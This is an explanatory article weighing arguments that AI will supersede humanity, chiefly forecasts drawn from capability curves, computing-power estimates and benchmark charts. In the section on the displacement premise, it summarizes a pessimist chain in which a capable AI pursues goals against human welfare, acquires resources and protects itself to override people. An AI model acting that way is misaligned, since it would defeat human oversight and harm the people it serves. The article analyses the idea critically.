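# Will AI supersede humanity? The arguments, and the use of capability curves to support them

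## What the claim says and how curves are used to support it

In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), supersession means that AI surpasses people in general ability and then displaces them from work, takes control of their affairs, or drives them extinct. One common argument that this will happen starts from a capability curve, a plot of some measure of machine ability against time, usually with a trend line fitted to the points. If the line climbs steadily, one can extend it until it crosses a level that represents human ability, and read off the date.

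The best-known curve of this kind comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR plots each model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes the conclusions people have drawn from the chart. Techno-optimists cite it as evidence that machines will soon be able to do most of what a skilled person can do, while people who worry about AI safety cite it as evidence of coming catastrophe. Chief executives have changed strategy because AI might one day replace whole departments. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that the chart also helped to stir calls for a slowdown of AI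 development. The chart doesn't measure job losses or the likelihood of an AI takeover, so these conclusions depend on further argument.

### Three claims under one word

The claim that machines will supersede us may mean any of three things. The task claim is that machines beat people at particular tasks. The generality claim is that they beat people at nearly all tasks. The displacement claim is that they put people out of work, take control from them or drive them extinct.

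Nobody seriously disputes the task claim. A pocket calculator satisfies it for arithmetic, and AI systems now satisfy it for work that very few people could do. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists among other feats an AI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and the conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Such evidence accumulates quickly, but it covers only the tasks that people chose to test. In January, METR (2026) reported that time horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where the AI has to operate a computer by sight. The software figures alone would not have revealed this gap, which newer models may have narrowed.

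The generality claim also varies in strength, and it is easy to confuse one version with another. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organization RAND, collects definitions of human-level AI. One requires a machine that can do most human professions as well as a typical person, while another requires one that can match the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues set a still higher standard for superintelligence, which must be more capable than large organizations of people. A machine could meet the lowest of these standards years before it meets the highest.

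Whether machines displace people depends on further facts, which differ for work, control and existence. A firm replaces a worker when a machine does enough of the job at an acceptable cost and risk, and customers and the law permit it. People lose control if they hand decisions to machines and cannot take them back, or if machines seize those decisions. Human extinction would require machines with the means to cause it and either a reason to do so or no reason to avoid it. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accordingly separates the argument that accelerating progress leads to superintelligence from the argument that superintelligence is dangerous. The argument for danger needs the additional assumption that greater intelligence does not bring benevolence with it.

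AI researchers expect machines to outperform people long before they replace them. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labor was 2116. Neither date deserves much weight, because the answers depend on how the question is worded and AI has advanced a great deal since 2023. But the 69-year gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that outperforming people automatically leads to replacing them.

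Displacement can also happen before AI becomes general. The task claim alone is enough for a machine to take over one trade, and Sarma and colleagues point out that dangerous abilities, such as those in cyberattack or biology, may arrive before general ones.

### How a curve produces a date

Suppose a testing firm measures translation software once a year. (The figures are invented.) The score is the average number of pages the best program translates before it makes a serious mistake. In year 0 the score is 2 pages, and over the next five years it is 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64.

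This is exponential growth, which multiplies the score by the same factor in equal periods of time, whereas linear growth adds the same amount. The doubling time here is one year. A score that starts at $y_0$ and has a doubling time of $d$ years reaches $y_0 \times 2^{t/d}$ after $t$ years.

On a linear scale with one millimeter of height per page, the six scores stand at 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 millimeters. The first three lie almost flat along the bottom, and the final year accounts for half the chart's height, so growth seems to start suddenly after a period of little change. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiplications. If each doubling takes up ten millimeters, the same points stand at 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 millimeters, in a straight line. The logarithmic chart is better for checking whether the growth rate has changed, since any change bends the line, but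 it also makes distant levels look close.

How close the machine appears to human performance depends on the human baseline, the measured human performance to which its score is compared. If professional translators average 1,000 pages between serious mistakes, that level is one meter up the linear chart, more than fifteen times as high as the last point, but only about four centimeters above the last point on the logarithmic chart. Extending the line beyond year 5 is extrapolation, and the extended line crosses the baseline in year 9, when the rule gives 1,024 pages.

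If the firm had instead tested language students, who manage 250 pages, the crossing would have fallen in year 7. With the best specialists, who manage 4,000, it would have fallen in year 11. So if the growth continues, a sixteenfold disagreement about what counts as human performance changes the date by only four years. Predictions of the score are much less reliable. A short, noisy record might not distinguish a doubling time of 10 months from one of 14 months, and after ten years of extrapolation those two rates give scores that differ by a factor of about eleven.

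All of this changes if the growth has a ceiling. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off. Imagine that the software can never get past 800 pages, because the remaining mistakes come from ambiguities that only a phone call to the author would settle. With a ceiling $K$, the score after $t$ years becomes

$$\frac{K}{1 + (K/y_0 - 1) \times 2^{-t/d}}$$

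and the two rules compare as follows.

| Year | Exponential (pages) | Sigmoid with ceiling of 800 (pages) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 8 | 7.9 |
| 3 | 16 | 15.7 |
| 4 | 32 | 30.8 |
| 5 | 64 | 59.4 |
| 7 | 256 | 194 |
| 9 | 1,024 | 450 |
| 11 | 4,096 | 670 |

Up to year 5 the two columns never differ by more than about 7%, which a modest measurement error would hide, but after that they diverge widely. On the sigmoid, the software overtakes the students between years 7 and 8 and never overtakes the professionals. Its inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow, comes at half the ceiling, between years 8 and 9. The slowdown is visible earlier on a logarithmic chart, where the line has already lost half its original slope by the inflection point, but even there almost none of it is visible at year 5.

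METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives this difficulty as one reason for not fitting a sigmoid to the time-horizon data, since small differences in the data produce wildly different ceilings when only the left side of the curve is visible. This is a fair reason to distrust an estimated ceiling, but it isn't evidence that no ceiling exists.

### The argument in five premises

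Someone who concludes from the translation scores that human translators will be out of work soon after year 9 relies on five premises. Anyone who uses capability curves to argue that AI will supersede humanity relies on the same five.

1. The quantity plotted tracks ability.
2. That quantity has grown by a regular rule.
3. The rule will hold until some date.
4. A known level of the quantity corresponds to human ability.
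5. Reaching that level brings displacement.

Premises 1 to 4 yield a date on which machines match people at whatever the quantity tracks. If it tracks a narrow set of tasks, the result is the task claim with a date attached. Displacement enters only with premise 5, which is not about the curve at all. The argument is also only as probable as its premises taken together. A person who gives each premise four chances in five, granted the ones before it, should give the whole chain about one chance in three. (The conclusion could still be true for other reasons.)

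Premise 1 is easy to miss because it is often implied by word choice. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses a seven-month doubling time to project the capability of AI systems within six years. The arithmetic is sound, since six years contain slightly more than ten doublings. But the doubling was in the difficulty of the tasks that AI models could complete, and it takes a further step to treat that as general capability. Critics call this an issue of construct validity, which is whether a measure captures the ability it is meant to represent. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) objects that tests a computer can score favor clear-cut tasks over messy ones, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing far shorter tasks in real research work than the charts imply.

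The objection that growth will level off targets premise 3, and sometimes premise 2. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a sigmoid to METR's figures and found an inflection point in June 2025, before the paper was written. Later models have made that estimate outdated. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update still finds exponential improvement in some capabilities, but weaker results on tasks that call for judgment. Still, Ge and colleagues also argued more generally that the data alone cannot rule out either an exponential or a sigmoid, and the invented table supports this. Defending premise 3 therefore requires an account of what drives the growth and why it will last.

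Two other objections to premise 3 do not depend on fitting curves. Genewein and colleagues note that in finite natural systems, frictions usually turn runaway growth into an S-shaped curve, though nobody knows where AI's growth would level off. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios of gradual takeover for assuming that nothing hinders technical progress, when it takes place within a society that can respond. Such a response could slow the growth, or it could block the displacement without slowing the growth, in which case premise 5 fails instead.

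Premise 4 is difficult to apply because it requires deciding which people, working under which conditions, set the human level. METR timed skilled professionals who had about five years of relevant experience on average but were new to each task. It therefore compares its results with the work of a new hire or a freelancer, and an employee who knows the project well might finish in much less time. Time horizons, unlike the translation score, also lack a natural human level, because people can work on a single project for years. Anyone who wants a crossing date has to choose a task length to count as the human level.

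Objections to premise 5 accept that AI will have the ability but deny that the consequence follows. METR warns that an 8-hour time horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs, partly because most jobs involve other people and standards of success that no program can score. The case for extinction depends on further steps. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the chains of reasoning that pessimistic speakers use. In the most common one, a highly capable AI pursues goals at odds with human welfare, acquires resources and protects itself to achieve them, and so overrides or displaces humanity. Even a steep capability curve supports only the first step, that AI becomes highly capable.

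### Four positions

People who think the curves show that AI will soon supersede humanity accept all five premises, at least for the next few years. They also argue that skeptics have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), an essay from the American think tank FAI, attributes this to "exponential blindness".

Others expect machines to surpass and displace people for reasons other than the curves. They think curves cannot predict when this will happen, because they doubt that anyone can pick the right quantity to measure, the right rule for extrapolating it, or the right human level to compare it with.

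Others expect growth to level off, so they reject premise 3. They need to say roughly where the ceiling lies, because a ceiling far above human ability would not prevent supersession.

Finally, some hold that AI will not displace people, however capable it becomes. They can accept the first four premises and still think the outcome depends on costs, laws, institutions and what people choose to hand over to AI. Someone can hold this view and also expect growth to level off.

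## The argument from growing computing power

Extending a capability curve to the human level requires knowing where that level lies. Time horizons give no obvious answer, but computing power seems to. The human brain is a physical system that processes information at some finite rate, so a computer of some finite speed could presumably do the same work. The amount of computation a dollar buys has grown roughly exponentially for more than a century. By extending this trend to the brain's rate, one can calculate when an affordable computer will match a brain.

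The strongest form of the argument is that a shortage of computation has been the main obstacle to AI, and that once computation is plentiful, people can find the right software by trial and error, by letting programs learn from examples, or as a last resort by copying the brain. It doesn't depend on such a computer being intelligent as soon as it is switched on. Nor do people need to understand intelligence first, since it evolved without anyone understanding it. And because computing power grows exponentially, even a large error in estimating the brain's computing power shifts the date by a modest number of years.

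### Sizing the brain from the retina

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Moravec (1998) began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it well, and roboticists had already written programs that do a similar job. He measured computing speed in millions of instructions per second (MIPS) and reasoned as follows.

1. The retina reports on edges and motion at about a million points, roughly ten times a second.
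2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or one motion.
3. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 instructions per second, which is 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 100 million MIPS, or $10^{14}$ instructions per second.

Step 4 assumes that tissue throughout the brain does about as much useful computation per cubic centimeter as the retina. Moravec's own figures also support a much lower answer. He puts the retina at 100 million neurons and the brain at 100 billion, so scaling by neurons instead of volume multiplies the retina's figure by only 1,000 and yields 1 million MIPS.

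Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Moravec equated this with 3 million MIPS on a general-purpose computer, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded about as plausible, so the check doesn't constrain the estimate much.

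The largest supercomputers of 1998 could already reach a few million MIPS. But Moravec didn't expect anyone to use a $20 million machine to imitate one person, so he asked when the necessary power would cost about $1,000. AI programs of the day typically had about 500 MIPS available. Reaching 100 million MIPS would take a 200,000-fold increase, or between 17 and 18 doublings. Computers had doubled in performance every 18 months in the 1980s and seemed to be doubling every 12 months by the late 1990s. The slower rate gives a date of about 2024 and the faster one about 2016. Moravec's own forecast was the 2020s.

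The paper also offers an explanation for why AI disappointed people for so long. Between 1960 and 1990, computers in general became about 100,000 times as powerful, but AI researchers moved to ever cheaper machines, so the power available to a single AI program stayed near 1 MIPS. By Moravec's conversion, that is a hundredth of a housefly's computing power. After 1990 the power available doubled every year, and programs began to read print, recognize speech and steer vehicles. In robot vision, 1 MIPS was enough to track a white line, 10 MIPS to follow complex gray patches, and 100 MIPS to follow a road. This is some evidence that ability increases with computing power, although programs improved along with the machines, and Moravec chose the examples.

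In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec expected machines to start rivaling human intelligence by 2050, some decades after he expected the hardware to become cheap.

### The price of a calculation

One of the most familiar charts in the debate comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), which plots how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy with each of 49 machines, from early mechanical calculators to personal computers. The line bends upward even on a logarithmic scale because the doubling time kept shrinking, from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966 and about one year by 2001. A version extended through the 21st century marks the levels of an insect brain, a mouse brain, a human brain and all human brains together, and the curve climbs past each of them.

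To place the human mark, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection. The result, $2 \times 10^{16}$ calculations per second, is 200 times Moravec's figure. His fitted curve for $V$, the calculations per second that $1,000 buys, is

$$\log_{10} V = 6 \times 3.4^{(\text{year} - 1900)/100} - 11$$

which gives about 2.5 billion for the year 2000 and crosses the human mark around 2023. It reaches the level of all human brains around 2049. The upward bend matters less to the first of these dates than one might expect. Had growth simply continued at the curve's slope in 2000, the crossing would have come around 2028.

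Kurzweil's reason for expecting the curve to continue is a feedback loop that he calls the law of accelerating returns. People use each generation of tools to build the next. Suppose the power of computers is proportional to $W$, the accumulated knowledge of how to build them, and that this knowledge grows in proportion to the computing done. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, at rate $g$, then

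$$\frac{dW}{dt} = k e^{gt} W, \qquad W = W_0 \exp\left[\frac{k}{g}\left(e^{gt} - 1\right)\right]$$

where $k$ sets how strongly computing feeds back into knowledge. The exponent itself grows exponentially, so the doubling time keeps shrinking. (The closed form that Kurzweil prints for this model grows more slowly, with an exponent proportional to $t^2$.)

He accepted that any single technology follows a sigmoid curve, and he expected Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019. But vacuum tubes had replaced relays, transistors had replaced tubes, and integrated circuits had replaced individual transistors, each as its predecessor ran out of room to improve. He expected three-dimensional circuits to come next. These past replacements are a good reason to doubt predictions that growth will end because one technology is nearing its limit, though they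 don't guarantee that the next technology will arrive on time.

Kurzweil called the hardware "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level ability. He thought the software would come largely from scanning the brain and copying its design, eventually with robots the size of blood cells, which he expected by 2030. His best-known dates therefore concern ability and its consequences. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has repeatedly given 2029 as the year by which AI will match people at every task. He forecasts that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines, an event he calls the Singularity. He expects people and machines to combine into a civilization that he still regards as human, although he is often cited for the view that machines will supersede us.

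### The cost of training a mind

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the computation needed to run a mind. A modern AI system also has to learn its abilities through training, which takes far more computation than running the finished system for a moment. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a draft report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI (TAI). According to a guide to the report by the research group Epoch AI, Cotra meant a model that, run in many copies, would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did.

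She measured computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one piece of arithmetic such as an addition. Her formula for most of the estimates is

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

Here $F$ is the computation the model performs in a "subjective second", the time it takes to process what a person processes in one second. $P$ is the number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. $K P^{\alpha}$ is the number of learning episodes that a model of that size needs, a relationship Cotra extrapolated from existing systems. $H$ is the length of an episode in subjective seconds, roughly how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether it acted well. Guessing the next word of a text gives feedback almost at once, but mastering a new profession might require feedback over months or years.

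Cotra estimated that the brain performs about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second and assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, because engineers' designs seemed less efficient than nature's. She then used the usual ratios in neural networks to estimate that the model would have about $3 \times 10^{14}$ parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain. She considered values of $H$ from one second to 32 years and divided this range into three anchors. She based three more anchors on other comparisons with biology.

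| Anchor | What it takes as its guide | Median training FLOP | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, episodes of up to 17 minutes | $10^{31}$ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, episodes of 1 to 32 years | $3 \times 10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, episodes of 17 minutes to about 12 days | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
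| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, episodes centered on about a year | $10^{38}$ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | $10^{41}$ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low.

The lifetime and evolution anchors do not use the formula. The lifetime anchor starts with a brain performing $10^{15}$ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, which totals $10^{24}$ FLOP. Cotra put the requirement about a thousand times higher, partly because AI systems need much more experience than people do. She then raised it again because, if training were cheaper, someone would already have made enormous profits from it. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about $10^{21}$ tiny creatures were alive at any time, each with a nematode worm's nervous system performing $10^4$ FLOP per second, and multiplied their combined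 rate by the $10^{16}$ seconds since neurons appeared.

Cotra derived the dates from three trends, which she projected from 2025 onward. The price of computation halves every 2.5 years. The budget of the largest training run doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the output of the world's largest economy. Better algorithms halve the computation required every two to three years. Together, these trends multiply effective compute (training computation times the gains from better algorithms) by about 2.5 a year. If a company spends $1 billion in 2025 on a run of $4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, which is roughly Cotra's starting point, the median for the medium-horizon anchor is 75 million times that amount of computation. Reaching it would take about 20 years at that rate, or slightly more if the budget reaches its limit on the way. Cotra weighted the dates from all the anchors and got a 10%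 chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100.

### Adding up orders of magnitude

By 2024, AI models had a long enough record to extrapolate from without estimating the brain's computing power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, did this in *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024). He uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He counted orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, in effective compute, which combines training computation and algorithmic efficiency. Each had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, so effective compute was growing roughly tenfold a year.

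To translate this into ability, he compared OpenAI's successive language models with children at school.

| Model | Training FLOP | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | $4 \times 10^{21}$ | Preschooler |
| GPT-3 (2020) | $3 \times 10^{23}$ | Elementary school pupil |
| GPT-4 (2023) | $8 \times 10^{24}$ to $4 \times 10^{25}$ | Smart high school student |

Effective computing power, which includes algorithmic gains, grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Aschenbrenner expected it to grow by another 3 to 6 by the end of 2027, with a best guess of 5. He argued that if the earlier increase had taken models from the level of a preschooler to that of a high school student, a similar increase could plausibly take them to the level of an expert who does the work of an AI researcher.

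He added another source of progress, which he called "unhobbling", meaning changes that let a model use abilities it already has. These include letting it reason step by step before answering and giving it tools such as a web browser. He cited METR's finding that such changes, along with further training, had raised GPT-4's success rate on a set of longer tasks from 5% to nearly 40%.

The computation figures in this argument are fairly solid, but the school grades are not measurements. Aschenbrenner himself called the comparison flawed, since GPT-4 far surpassed high school students at some things and failed at others that they find easy. The record does not show that the next five orders of magnitude must add as much capability as the previous five. The scale also has only three levels, and the level that matters for displacement lies beyond them. The total also leaves out unhobbling, the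 part of the forecast most relevant to jobs. Unhobbling was supposed to turn a chatbot into something like a coworker, but Aschenbrenner conceded that it was hard to put on the same scale as the other factors.

Aschenbrenner also took seriously the possibility that progress would stall for lack of training text. Meta had trained Llama 3 on over 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while one large collection of web pages contained only about 30 trillion after duplicates were removed. More computation helps little without new data. He replied that companies would find ways to learn more from the same data, much as a student learns more from a textbook by working through the problems than by skimming it. He also pointed to the Go program AlphaGo, which learned from human games and then surpassed human players by playing against itself.

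### How far an error in the brain estimate moves the date

Estimates of the brain's computing power vary widely. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated that matching the brain would most plausibly take between $10^{13}$ and $10^{17}$ FLOP per second, a ten-thousandfold range. Moravec's and Kurzweil's figures both fall within it, if one treats their instructions and calculations as roughly equivalent to FLOP. A range this wide might seem to make any predicted date worthless.

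How much it matters depends on the rate of growth. If the true requirement is $k$ times the estimate, and the available computation grows by a factor of $g$ a year, the crossing comes later by

$$\frac{\log k}{\log g} \text{ years}$$

If price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, it grows by a factor of about 1.32 a year, so a tenfold error shifts the forecast by 8.3 years. Training computation has grown much faster, because companies have also been spending more. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) cites estimates, based on data from Epoch AI, that training computation grows 3.6-fold a year and that algorithms add a threefold annual gain. Together these give about 10.7-fold annual growth in effective compute.

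| What grows | Factor per year | Delay from a tenfold error | Delay from a 10,000-fold error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar | 1.32 | 8.3 years | 33 years |
| Training computation | 3.6 | 1.8 years | 7.2 years |
| Training computation, at a faster rate | 4.5 | 1.5 years | 6.1 years |
| Effective compute | 10.7 | 1.0 year | 3.9 years |

The delays are about twice as long under Cotra's method. She found that a model ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much computation to train, because it needs more data as well as more computation to run. Carlsmith's whole range then corresponds to a delay of about 14 years at 3.6-fold growth, or 8 years at 10.7-fold growth.

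This supports the claim that mistakes about the brain shift the forecast date only a little, as long as computing power keeps growing exponentially at a fast rate. Mistakes about the growth rate itself can shift it a lot. Crossing Cotra's 75-million-fold gap takes about 20 years if effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, but less than 8 years if it grows 10.7-fold. The comparison in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* supports this. When participants in a forecasting tournament supplied their own inputs for Cotra's model, most of the difference in the resulting dates came from how fast they expected prices to fall and spending to rise. Cotra had used single numbers for such rates, so, as *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objects, uncertainty about them did not widen the spread of her final dates. According to Alexander, her worst error was in algorithmic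 progress, the input she had studied least, which she put at about 30% a year.

### Whether computation is the right thing to count

The oldest objection is that a computer as fast as a brain still needs the right program to do anything intelligent, and more speed does not supply one. Moravec and Kurzweil agreed, and each allowed extra time for the software. Cotra went further by including in her estimate the computation needed to find the program by training. She could not show that training would find it, but she thought it about 80% likely that the long-horizon anchor, or one requiring less computation, would be enough.

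Progress since 2020 has supported her on this point. Alexander judges that AI has improved mainly through more computation, and that better algorithms have acted much like a multiplier on it, as her model assumed. This is good evidence that more computation makes AI more capable, at least on the tasks people test. It is weaker evidence that AI will reach the human level when it matches the brain's computation, because a model that improves steadily with computation could reach that level with far less than a brain uses, or need far more.

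The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the comparison with biology in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The essay, written largely as invented dialogues, opens with an imaginary Moravec announcing in 1988 that human-level AI will arrive around 2010. Yudkowsky agrees that it will arrive eventually, because human brains show that the problem has a solution. But he denies that anyone can predict when from the brain's use of resources, since brains and computers use resources so differently. He points out that the brain consumes about 20 watts, yet nobody infers that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He also considers Cotra's dates too late, because researchers would look for methods that need less computation and would probably find one before brute force became feasible.

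The comparison with watts is a little unfair, because extra computation has a record of making programs more capable and extra electricity doesn't. But it still exposes a gap in the argument, because that record doesn't show why the amount of computation in a brain, a lifetime or the history of evolution should be the amount needed. Cotra's anchors span thirteen orders of magnitude because biology doesn't determine how much is needed.

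In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, defended the report while agreeing with most of the specific criticisms he had heard. He valued the method for the limits it places on when AI will arrive. Training one giant model with the methods of 2020 is an unusually wasteful route to AI. If even that route becomes affordable by some year, AI will probably exist by then, and a cleverer route would only bring it forward. This answers much of Yudkowsky's objection, but the argument then proves less. An upper limit in the 2050s is a reason to expect human-level AI this century, but it doesn't show whether 2030 is more likely than 2045. The limit also holds only if computation keeps growing as forecast and one of the anchors is high enough.

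The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis raised a different complaint against Kurzweil, who presents computing as one case of an acceleration that began with the first living cells. The evidence for that larger trend is a series of milestones, such as the Cambrian explosion, the appearance of *Homo sapiens* and the invention of the wheel, with ever shorter gaps between them. Modis objects that Kurzweil selected the milestones to fit the curve. The danger is real even for an honest compiler, because people remember recent events in more detail than ancient ones, and almost any list of great events will therefore look crowded near the present. The chart of computer prices is much less exposed to this criticism. Kurzweil chose his 49 machines too, but each has a speed and a price that others can check, and Moravec found the same upward bend with 150 machines. (Modis also argues that such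 growth follows a sigmoid, which is a separate objection.)

So the historical curve for computing is sound, but the argument is weaker on what now sustains the growth. Moravec had a good answer to engineers who predicted that chips would stop getting cheaper. Engineers had predicted the same in the mid-1970s, when the smallest features measured about 3 micrometers, and progress had then sped up. But cheaper chips explain only a small part of the recent growth in training computation, which Aschenbrenner attributes mainly to investment. If price-performance improves 1.32-fold a year and training computation grows 3.6-fold, larger budgets and longer training runs must together supply the remaining factor of about 2.7. If budgets supplied all of it, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion to $300 billion in less than six years. That is roughly 1% of the annual output of the United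 States, the point at which Cotra assumed spending could no longer outpace the economy. From then on, unless algorithms made up the difference, a tenfold error in the brain estimate would shift the projected date by closer to eight years than to two.

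## The argument from rising performance on tasks

Anyone who argues from computing power has to guess how much computation a mind requires. Comparing machines and people on the same work avoids that guess. If programs did some kind of work badly ten years ago, do it about as well as people now, and are still improving, the brain's computing power hardly matters. Test results also reflect every source of progress, including the unhobbling that Aschenbrenner had to leave out of his total.

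People who argue this way can support premises 1 and 4 better than Moravec or Kurzweil could, because they plot performance itself and measure the human level instead of estimating it from the retina. Their support for premise 3 is weaker. Falling chip prices and growing budgets have known causes, but a rising test score comes with no explanation of why it rises. The case for extending the trend therefore depends largely on how regular it has been.

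### Charts with people at zero

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmarks differ in difficulty and often in units, so a chart that shows several of them together needs a common scale. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, placed the first system's score on each benchmark at −1 and human performance at 0. If the first system scored $s$, people scored $h$ and today's best system scores $x$, its place on the chart is

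$$\frac{x - h}{h - s}$$

Suppose the first system answered 50% of the questions correctly, people answer 90%, and the best system now answers 80%. The best system's rescaled score is (80 − 90) / (90 − 50), or −0.25, so three quarters of the original gap has closed. A score above zero means that the system did better than the people who took the test.

Readers of the chart were struck by how much steeper the recent lines were. Machines took decades to reach the human level on the older benchmarks but only a few years on the newer ones. When researchers introduced GLUE, a collection of language tests, in 2018, they thought it was beyond the methods of the time. Within a year, models scored so well that there was little room left for improvement, and by 2021 they also held the top places on its harder successor, SuperGLUE.

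Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* extends the chart to 12 benchmarks and to 2023, and uses a scale from −100 to 0. The tests range from reading handwritten digits to solving school mathematics problems and writing code. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), has a similar chart but expresses each year's best score as a percentage of the human one. On that scale, the first system in the example scores 56% and the current one 89%.

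Both scales can mislead. On the percentage scale, a program that guesses at random on a four-option test gets 25% of the questions right, which is 28% of a human score of 90. On the −1 to 0 scale, a system's position depends on the first system's score. If the first system had scored 10 instead of 50, the same score of 80 would be plotted at −0.125, half as far from the human score.

Stanford HAI reports that by the end of 2025 the best models had met or passed the human baseline in recognizing images, understanding English and answering general-knowledge questions. They had reached or approached it on doctoral-level science questions and competition mathematics. They were still below it at operating a computer, but their success rate rose that year from roughly 12% to 66.3%, within 6 percentage points of the human rate.

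It is natural to infer that models will pass the human score on the next benchmark too. The record is strong evidence for the task claim, because models have passed the human score on so many benchmarks and the tests have become harder. It is weaker evidence for the generality claim, because the benchmarks are not a random sample of the work that people do. Test designers often pick questions because current models fail them, so scores on a new benchmark start artificially low and have a long way to rise. Kiela and colleagues warned against reading their chart as a record of human-like ability. Models that scored above 90% on two standard tests of reasoning about sentences could not exceed 50% on questions that people had written to fool such models.

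The lines also stop being informative shortly after they cross zero. Nobody can answer more than 100% of the questions, so in the example no machine can rise above (100 − 90) / 40, or +0.25. A machine slightly better than people and one vastly better than people would get nearly the same score. Errors in the answer key can lower the ceiling further. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when it no longer separates the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) measures this by comparing the spread of the leading scores with their statistical uncertainty, on an index where values near 1 mean that the differences could be noise. The index is 0.92 for Math-500, a set of mathematics problems, and 0.22 for Humanity's Last Exam, a newer and much harder test. A test can be saturated even if machines haven't mastered it. LiveBench has an index of 0.99, although the leading models score only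 about 79% on it.

A chart of saturating benchmarks shows that machines keep catching up with humans, but it gives no trend that anyone could extend beyond the human level, because that requires a scale with no maximum score.

### Tasks measured in human working time

METR's time horizon has no upper limit, because a task can always take longer. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord calls human time a "common currency" that allows comparisons between very different tasks. Measuring in minutes also puts the weakest and strongest models on one chart, from GPT-2, which can barely pick the right file from a list, to a model that can spend hours debugging a program.

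Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, of which these are examples.

| Task | Time a skilled person needs |
|---|---|
| Say which of four files is a shell script | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a program that converts data to another format, inferring the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
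| Make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster on a graphics chip | 8 hours |

The tasks come from three suites. HCAST supplies 97 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take people between 1 minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench adds seven machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. METR wrote the remaining 66, single steps that take 1 to 30 seconds, because the earliest models would all have scored zero on anything longer. A program scores every task.

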